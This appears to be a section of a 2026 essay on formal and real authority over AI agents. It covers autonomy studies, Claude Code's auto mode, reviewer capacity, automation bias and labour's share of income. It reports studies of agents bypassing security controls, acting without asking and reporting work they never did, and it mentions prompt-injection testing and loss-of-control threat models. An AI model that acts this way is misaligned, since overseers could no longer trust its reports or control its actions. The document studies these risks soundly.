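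In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. The comparison is rough because the extrapolated numbers come from models' scores on a general capability index, and METR deliberately uses cleaner tasks than most jobs contain. Still, a gap of that size is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of an employee's task that AI can take over. The gap is also growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

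None of these tests can measure how much authority agents have. An agent in a METR test may do anything the test environment allows, because its actions have no real consequences. Finding out what people let agents do requires studying agents in use.

### How much freedom people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data. The first is traffic through the programming interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's Claude models. This traffic comes from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message. It sampled 998,481 of them. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, but almost all of them are about software.

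In Claude Code, a turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months of the study. The growth in independent work was concentrated in a tiny share of turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

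At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to intervening when something goes wrong.

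That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. There may also be a selection effect. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

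Claude also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This useful habit comes partly from training, so a developer that wanted longer uninterrupted runs could presumably train an agent to stop less often.

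On the programming interface, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of single actions, and a job can contain hundreds. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 200 tool calls would have about an 80% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.8). They almost certainly aren't spread evenly, since a coding agent may edit many files without doing anything permanent, while a customer-service agent sends one email after another. The average is therefore a poor guide to the riskiest uses.

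The study is also limited to one provider and a few months. Claude classified the tool calls because privacy rules prevented Anthropic from inspecting them directly. In checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement may be lower. But a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Trading cryptocurrency for profit was among the most autonomous uses, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades took place. So the data can't reliably distinguish an agent that drafts payments from one that makes them, the distinction that matters most for authority.

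### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If their length had depended only on what models could do, it should have jumped with each release. Another is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times staff stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

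Anthropic warns against directly comparing Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the length of its longest turns, about three quarters of an hour. The time horizon is the time a person would need for the work, while turn length is elapsed time. An agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would show no overhang.

Whether there is an overhang also depends on how many mistakes people can accept. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, so even a mediocre agent may deserve a lot of autonomy. The delivery company can't discard a payment once the agent has made it, so the same model could have a large overhang at drafting payments and none at making them. Anthropic similarly suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work takes much more effort than running a program.

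If the overhang is real, capability doesn't automatically turn into authority, because people had capable agents that they chose not to use fully. But it would also mean that authority could grow very quickly without any new model, as soon as people changed their settings or somebody changed the settings for them.

### When approval becomes automatic

Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Anthropic had announced that new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. An Anthropic employee told Willison that almost everyone at the company already worked this way.

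Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than programmers on their own machines, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. Anthropic also hired an outside company to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

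Willison agrees that auto mode is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from installing an innocent-looking software package that then steals data. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, limiting what they can do instead of relying on permissions.

Users in the February study each decided when they trusted their agent enough to stop approving its actions. By making auto mode the default, Anthropic made that decision for many users at once, though they could presumably change it back. The day-to-day power to permit or refuse actions moved to screening software whose rules Anthropic sets, not to the coding agent, so if users lost control, most of it went to Anthropic.

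Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring agents into more critical settings with wider affordances and permissions. They think that without careful management, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", where AI systems have enough capability, access and permission that misalignment or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. They argue from theory and give no probabilities. Coding agents have moved in the direction they describe, but coding tolerates mistakes unusually well. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent, so there is much less evidence about agents that handle money or medical records.

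A rival whose agent pays invoices on receipt may get supplier discounts that the delivery company misses while its own agent's drafts wait for the clerk. The owner would then have a reason to connect the agent to the bank, even if the agent had not improved.

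## When human supervision still decides the outcome

As long as the delivery company's agent only drafts payments, the clerk can refuse any of them. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents at home and at work. In their written answers, people often wanted the agent to do much of a task while a person kept the final say, as the clerk does. The paper opens with an imagined user, Maya, whose agent has drafted an email to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner. She approves all four with a tap. Maya had the final say each time, but it is hard to argue that she made the decisions.

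### Why an uninformed owner says yes

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority comes from a mathematical model of one principal and one agent. Suppose the delivery company's owner wants to open a depot and asks a manager to find a site. The sites all look alike at first, and at least one would lose so much money that the owner would never pick blindly. Four quantities matter:

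- B is the owner's profit from the site that is best for the owner.
- p is the chance that the owner finds out what the sites are worth.
- a is the chance that the manager finds out.
- c is congruence. In the simplest version, it is the chance that the manager's favourite site is also the owner's. If it isn't, the manager's favourite earns the owner nothing.

An owner who knows the sites picks the best one, whatever the manager proposes. If only the manager knows them, the manager proposes their own favourite. The owner can expect cB from agreeing and nothing from refusing, so the owner agrees. If neither of them knows, no depot opens. The owner's expected profit is therefore

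pB + (1 − p)acB − the cost of the owner's own investigation

and the manager has real authority with probability (1 − p)a.

Suppose B is £100,000 and c is 0.9. A diligent owner with an average manager might have p = 0.8 and a = 0.5. The owner then picks the site 80% of the time and the manager 10% of the time, and the expected profit is £89,000 before the cost of investigating. If an AI system that nearly always knows the sites (a = 0.99) replaces the manager, and the owner cuts back on investigating until p = 0.05, the expected profit rises slightly, to about £90,000, but the AI system picks the site 94% of the time. The owner could not tell from the profits that real authority had moved. If the congruence c were only 0.3, the same change would cut the expected profit from £83,000 to £33,000.

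In the model, the owner also has a financial reason to cut back. Knowing the sites is worth (1 − ac)B more to the owner than agreeing with the manager. With c at 0.9, that is £55,000 with the average manager but about £11,000 with the AI system. The owner gains less from checking a better agent's work, so an owner who stops checking need not be lazy or careless.

This reasoning assumes that the owner knows c. A real owner would see what each depot earned, but not what a rejected site would have earned, and would have to investigate some sites to find out. An owner who never checks also cannot learn whether it is safe to skip the checks.

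The right to decide still has some value when the person who holds it is ignorant. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider "hard" information, which the principal can verify once the agent reveals it. An ignorant principal can then refuse any proposal until the agent proves it harmless. For example, the owner may not know which site is best but can still insist on seeing a flood survey.

### When the agent is faster than the reviewer

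Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that give subordinates more real authority while the boss keeps the right to decide. A boss with more subordinates has less attention for each, and a boss in a hurry checks less. In their model of urgent decisions, each day spent investigating loses a day's profit, so a product that will soon be obsolete gets only a cursory look. If the subordinate's preferences are close enough to the boss's, the boss approves without looking. AI agents increase both the overload and the time pressure, because one person can start dozens of them and each may finish before that person has read the previous one's report.

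The model doesn't fully apply to AI. Human subordinates investigate less if they expect the boss to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its bosses have slightly too much to supervise. An AI agent presumably doesn't lose motivation when a person rejects its work, so this reason for light supervision mostly disappears. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, also reject the assumption that the agent has interests of its own, and worry instead about misalignment and behavioural drift. Either would lower c in the model.

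A reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on how they choose which actions to check. Suppose agents at a large company take 10,000 actions a day and one reviewer can check 80, spending six minutes on each. If the reviewer picks at random, a single disastrous payment has a 99.2% chance of escaping review.

Random checks are much better for measuring mistakes than for stopping them. If 1% of actions are wrong, the reviewer will find about 16 of the 2,000 mistakes the agents make in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to estimate how common mistakes are and perhaps to identify a cause. Removing that cause could prevent many of the mistakes in later months.

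To stop a particular mistake in advance, the reviewer has to concentrate on the actions that matter most. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter rules for irreversible tasks, such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. Suppose 80 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, which matches the 0.8% share that Anthropic found among its customers' tool calls. If the company's software labels them correctly, one reviewer can check them all.

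Now suppose that one in ten of the irreversible actions is mislabelled. Eight a day then go ahead unseen, or about 2,000 in a working year. The reviewer has eight spare checks a day, but using them on a random sample of the remaining actions would catch a mislabelled one only once or twice a year.

Mislabeling reversible actions as irreversible does far more damage. If one in ten of the 9,920 reversible actions also has the wrong label, 992 of them join the 72 irreversible actions in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer can check only 80 of these 1,064 actions a day, and so sees only about five of the irreversible ones.

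| How the reviewer chooses 80 actions | Irreversible actions checked, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| At random | Fewer than 1 |
| From correct labels | 80 |
| From labels that miss one in ten irreversible actions | 72 |
| From labels that are wrong for one in ten of all actions | About 5 |

The company could hire 13 more reviewers to get through the queue. It could also stop judging actions one by one and send every action that uses the bank connection to a reviewer. This would limit permissions rather than improve the labels, and it would work as long as the agents had no other way to pay.

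Dangerous actions may also be more likely than others to be mislabeled. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of them. The more severe a type of failure seemed, the harder people expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The types rated as both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent never did. These ratings are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per type, not measured detection rates. But if agents label their own actions, an agent that misreports what it did will also mislead the reviewer about what to check.

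Reversible actions need some supervision too, because someone has to notice a mistake before reversing it. Baum and colleagues use the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If it is a little too quick to turn down students, the head could fix any one refusal with an apology, but after a year the students may have stopped writing. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, and a monthly total of refusals would be too coarse to reveal the problem.

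Baum and colleagues therefore want people to supervise more before the agent starts. The head would set out rules, values and the conditions under which the secretary must ask, then inspect what happened and revise them. This makes much better use of the head's limited attention, since one rule can govern thousands of messages. But the head must anticipate what could go wrong, or at least recognise it afterwards.

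### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer needs more than time. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99 for their paper *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). All the developers had at least three years of professional experience. "Vibing" in the title means trusting an agent's code without carefully reading it.

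Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, and all nine were working in their own area of expertise. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas. They let the agent lead the programming and didn't necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and tested the results. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more but never let an agent carry out more than six steps at once. In the survey, 12 people said agents were unsuitable for replacing human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they were suitable.

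The results fit Aghion and Tirole's model well, because the developers who knew the subject were the ones who checked everything. But the results probably overstate how much developers check, since people are likely to be more careful than usual when researchers are watching over Zoom, and only 6% of those invited to the survey answered it. The volume of code has also grown. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines before coding agents to between 10,000 and 20,000, which is more than anyone could read carefully each week while doing other work.

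Delegation can also weaken the knowledge that supervision depends on. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Randomly chosen students used an agent that edited the code directly, while the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. Afterwards, everyone had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

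Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding their code, which is conventionally a large gap. They did only slightly better at adding features, and did worse once the analysis adjusted for the better code they started with. Among the agent's users, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished pages could not have told who was able to supervise the agent.

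Students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. These subgroups had only six or seven students each, and the students who reviewed changes had also scored higher on a background quiz, so reviewing may not explain the difference between the subgroups.

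The experiment covered one small task in one sitting, and the students didn't know they would be asked questions. A professional who expects to maintain a program for years would have more reason to study it. But the experiment shows that someone can direct an agent, approve its work and get a good result while knowing too little to notice a subtle mistake.

### Supervising work that one cannot read

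Ferris and Bonilla studied the operator of a healthcare practice's software platform, who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have read the code. Coding agents wrote the whole system, including scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice in the summer of 2026 and compared the answers with six months of project records.

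The operator described each feature and approved the agent's approach before the work began. The finished code went through automated tests, and then a second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed it. The operator then tried the feature on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live system without the operator's explicit approval. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing patients' data. The operator had delegated the programming and most of the technical review, but still decided what went live and which lessons the agents carried into later sessions.

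To see how good the accumulated checks were, Ferris and Bonilla compared them with four outside references, three lists of common software weaknesses and the security rule in American health-privacy law. Nobody had consulted these when creating the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the 84 items that applied, or 82%. This is impressive for somebody who could not write the software, although the models may well have learned the public lists in training. It also shows only that a relevant check existed, and some of the platform's checks did not work:

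- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 checks out of 100 had crashed and the other 80 had passed, it would have shown 100%.
- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

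The operator's supervision worked best for things they could try out, such as a booking page, and was weakest for things they knew about only from other software, such as backups. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operator had real authority over the booking page. For backups, the operator mostly had the right to approve reports that the backups were working.

The operator learned to demand better evidence, telling Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, the operator had agents recreate a fault to see whether the test would catch it. This takes no skill in reading code, but it requires thinking of the right fault. The second agent's opinion was also less independent than it looked, because it came from the same family of models as the first. The study covers one person, who helped to build the system it examines. We can't tell from it how many faults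 got through, or whether a less stubborn operator would have done as well.

### Automation bias and misplaced blame

An owner who can't tell the sites apart is right to accept a good manager's proposal. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves, even when the person could have found the mistake. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. They may have shown this bias, since they only had to read the screen to notice the danger.

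The bias gets worse when the system being reviewed is good. If an agent makes one mistake in 500 actions, a reviewer who checks 80 a day will see one about every six working days, so on most days careful reading finds nothing. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts in such work and that anomalies start to look normal. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans, and a company could similarly plant false invoices among the agent's drafts.

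Asking the agent to explain itself is a less reliable remedy. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations without improving the accuracy of the decisions people and AI made together. Making people think before they saw the recommendation reduced over-reliance but was less convenient. Tomašev and colleagues want people's trust to match what a system can do, which is difficult because models often sound confident when they are wrong.

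A reviewer with too little time or knowledge to change the outcome can still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If the delivery company gives one clerk 10,000 payments a day to approve, the clerk will have signed off on any disastrous payment without having had time to check it.

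Tomašev and colleagues believe that people who delegate should assign responsibility and authority together. Aghion and Tirole report a similar view among legal scholars, that liability should depend partly on real authority. A parent company that oversees two subsidiaries could have known what they were doing, so it should be more liable for them than one that oversees two hundred. By the same reasoning, the clerk would have a lot of responsibility for each of 80 payments and very little for each of 10,000.

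Somebody would still have to be responsible for the other payments. Baum and colleagues assign that responsibility to whoever set the agent to work, even if that person did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. In the delivery company, that would be the owner, who decided how many clerks to hire. This seems fairer than blaming the clerk, and it might also improve supervision, because an owner who can pass the blame to a clerk by paying one salary has little reason to pay for checks that work.

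### Who chooses the goals in an AI laboratory

AI companies probably use AI for a larger share of their work than any other employers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

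OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a figure the company published in October 2026 shows that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

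Both companies' figures suggest that people remain heavily involved, but neither measures how much those people decide. The 46% is a success rate for tasks that people had already chosen to give to an agent. DeepMind's 88% could include both an engineer who rejects a design and sketches a better one and an engineer who only tells the agent to continue. The other 12% might be trivial corrections or important changes that nobody looked at.

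Checking on training runs is also a kind of supervision. An agent that watches a run supplies the information people use to decide whether to stop it, and in Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority depends on who has the information. OpenAI's researchers could keep making every decision the company lists and still base many of them on an agent's summary. The company's description of who decides is therefore good evidence of formal authority but much weaker evidence of real authority.

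Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often the boss overrules the subordinate. They warn that the count needs correcting, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. If researchers turned down a third of the experiments that agents proposed, and this changed the direction of the research, people would be choosing the goals even if AI wrote every line of code. If they turned down one in a thousand, the agents might have learned what the researchers wanted, or the researchers might no longer know enough to object.

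## How a larger AI share of work affects income, ownership and economic decisions

In the depot example, an AI system replaced the manager, who lost a salary. The owner kept every depot and all the profit, but made hardly any of the decisions. Arguments about AI and the economy often assume that work, income, ownership and decisions move together, so it helps to separate four quantities:

- AI's task share is about who does the work.
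- Labour's share of income is the fraction of all income that people receive as pay for their work.
- People's share of wealth is the fraction of land, buildings, machines, software and companies that people own.
- People's share of economic decisions is the fraction of choices about what to buy, build and fund, and whom to hire, that people make.

A handoff of control over the economy would show up mainly in the fourth quantity, but most of the evidence concerns the first two.

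### From tasks to pay

Economists usually connect tasks to pay with a task-based model of production. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use a shirt as an example. Making and selling one involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing, and firms give each task either to labour or to capital, which includes software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which is called the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines shift the balance back, which is the reinstatement effect. Labour's share of income is then

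s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − g) / g) × r^(1 − σ))

Here s is labour's share of income, and g is the share of tasks people do, adjusted for differences in productivity. The ratio r is the cost of capital relative to labour for the same amount of effective work, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

In the simplest case, where σ is 1, each task receives a fixed share of spending. Then s equals g regardless of r, so if people do 60% of the tasks, they earn 60% of the income.

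Labour's share of income can be very different at other values of σ. Suppose people do 20% of the tasks and capital costs a quarter as much as labour. If σ is 0.5, the tasks depend heavily on one another, and labour gets a third of all income because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. If σ is 2, cheap machine work can largely replace human work, and labour gets only about 6%. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation lowers labour's share whatever the value of σ, but the size of the fall depends heavily on σ.

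Software development tasks probably depend on one another. Suppose coding is a third of the work behind a software release, and AI makes it three times as fast. If the rest, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before, a team can release only about 29% more software. AI's share of tasks can therefore grow much faster than its contribution to things people use.

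Reinstatement has been very important in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. But they also estimate that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker over the last 30 years of their data than in the decades before.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason not to count on new tasks to keep people in work. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do every task people can. The paper breaks work down into very small "atomistic" tasks and argues that new jobs only recombine them. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and evaluating, all of which people did long before such systems existed. If AI could do all the small tasks, it could presumably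 do the new jobs as well.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy has 100 households and a total income of 100 units a year, and σ is 1. Every household earns the same wages, but ten households own 90% of the capital that people hold. AI then takes over enough work to reduce people's share of tasks from 60% to 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, total income stays at 100.

| | Before | After, if people own all capital | After, if people own nine tenths |
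|---|---|---|---|
| People's share of tasks | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Labour income | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Capital income paid to people | 40 | 80 | 72 |
| Total human income | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Income of the ten wealthy households | 42 | 74 | 66.8 |
| Income of the other ninety | 58 | 26 | 25.2 |

In the last column, AI systems or firms without human owners hold the remaining tenth of the capital.

If people own all the capital, total human income doesn't change, but ninety of the hundred households lose more than half of their income. If AI systems hold a tenth of the capital, those ninety households together lose less than one further unit. How people divide capital among themselves therefore matters far more to most households than whether AI owns some of it.

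Growth could make up for the loss. Total pay is labour's share multiplied by everything the economy produces, so wages would recover to 60 if output tripled. The ninety households would be as well off as before once output had grown by a factor of about 2.2, though they would still receive only 26% of the income. (This assumes that the prices of what they buy don't rise.)

The table doesn't show who makes the decisions. The ten wealthy households in the middle column might study every investment themselves or leave all of them to AI without reviewing any.

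### How people could lose economic influence

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour about 60%. People can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. If AI did that work, they argue, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers. People would then have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

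In this account, firms have three incentives to use AI besides the pressure to keep up with competitors that hand decisions to it. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to software. The third incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, can operate before AI is good enough to do a job. If students expect AI to do accounting in ten years, fewer of them will train as accountants, and the shortage gives firms another reason to automate.

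These are good reasons to expect AI's task share to rise, but the effect on consumer power is less certain. Consumer spending already exceeds pay for labour, because people also spend pensions, benefits and income from property. In the middle column of the worked example, total human income doesn't fall, but wealthy people's preferences count for more. A baker who used to sell mostly to the ninety households would find that they had less than half as much to spend, while the ten wealthy households had far more. Power would be concentrated in fewer hands, but it would stay with humans, because the baker would still be serving people.

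People as a whole would lose influence over what the economy produces only if ownership or decisions also shifted to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to leave more hiring, investment and choice of suppliers to AI, and consumers to rely more on AI recommendations. In the extreme case, nearly all economic activity might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. To pay for that computing, AI systems would need money of their own, or would have to spend their owners' money in ways the owners didn't notice or couldn't stop.

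### What could happen to wages

Korinek and Suh model how wages might change as AI approaches the ability to do everything. They rank tasks by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time. At first, automation raises wages, because the economy becomes more productive and people are still scarce for the tasks machines can't do. But past a certain point there are more than enough people for the remaining tasks. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and wages fall sharply even though some work still needs people.

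The accumulation of capital works against this. The more machines there are, the scarcer and more valuable human work becomes, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several outcomes:

- If there are always harder tasks left for people, output and wages both rise forever, at about the pace of the past century in rich countries.
- If AI can do every task within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to about ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
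- If AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse and then recover when investment catches up.

They also consider "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even if machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing under full automation.

Kulveit and colleagues base their illustration of the future on this wage path. The path makes rising wages weak evidence of safety, since wages rise at first even in the scenarios where they later collapse. By the same reasoning, falling wages wouldn't prove that AI was about to take over all work.

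Restrepo, who co-authored the task-based model, is more optimistic about pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can in principle do any work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, AI eventually does all "bottleneck" work, which is work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. People may keep some "supplementary" work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance.

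Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because computing power is scarce and a person who does a job saves some of it. If replacing a worker takes £20 of computing an hour, the worker can earn up to £20 an hour, but not more, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income therefore tends towards zero as computing grows. Once AI does all the bottleneck work, the share cannot exceed

H / (Q + H)

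where Q is the economy's total computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace all human work.

That limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the economy's computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to replace each of the world's eight billion people, the economy's computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold before the formula capped labour's share at one half. The cap would fall to that level much sooner if AI could do the same work with fewer operations than a brain.

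Restrepo also concludes that people's total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much there as they used to. If that were more than they added to output elsewhere, moving them would raise total output. But production in a competitive economy is already as efficient as it can be, so their wages must be at least what they would produce in the zone.

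The conclusion holds for workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. It also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the zone must compete with AI for it and the argument fails. Restrepo does expect AI to help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh similarly find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals worsens the outlook for wages.

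Even if Restrepo is right about pay, people would lose the leverage that implicit alignment depends on. Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in a world with AGI. Workers might then gain nothing by going on strike, although they might be better paid than ever.

### What the labour share shows so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses another official measure, pay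 and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By this measure, 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of income went to workers. This measure covers the whole economy, so the 49.6% isn't comparable with the 52.7%.

AI probably explains little of this fall. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before modern chatbots. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) also describes drops in the 2000s, followed by another sharp fall after the pandemic. In Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the recent productivity gains predate AI. Those gains are also fairly ordinary, with output per hour growing by 2.3% a year since late 2019,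 compared with 2.2% since 1947.

Pay can also rise while workers' share of income falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that, over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, output per hour by 2.4%, and profits per unit of output at non-financial companies by 18.7%. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, argues that wages and salaries are only one part of national income, so their share alone doesn't show who benefits from growth. The middle column of the worked example shows why this is true, but the example also shows that capital income makes up for lost wages only if it reaches the households that lost them.

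The figures also cast some doubt on the premise of Kulveit and colleagues, based on a different dataset, that labour's share had been "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century, as they wrote in January 2025. If labour's share of nonfarm output has fallen by more than 13 percentage points since 1960, it fell without machines taking over people's economic decisions. A further fall could therefore point to problems with wages or inequality without meaning that AI was gaining control.

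### Whether people would keep the capital

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson finds the economic part of the gradual-disempowerment argument unconvincing as stated. He argues that people will stop earning wages but will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it as well as any machine could. Competition doesn't change this, because an owner can let AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still keep the proceeds.

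If AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, since anyone who buys more computing power can run more copies. The systems would then have almost nothing left to save or spend as they liked, and people could tax what remained.

Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people might own most of the capital. The notes conclude that these dynamics "strongly point towards significant concentration of economic power among humans", but not towards all humans losing it.

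Kulveit and Duvenaud reply for the paper in comments below the post. Kulveit doubts that people could simply own a slice of everything, because it is hard to track an economy that new technology is rapidly transforming. Duvenaud adds that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Consumer-protection laws can keep ordinary investors out of the fastest-growing companies.

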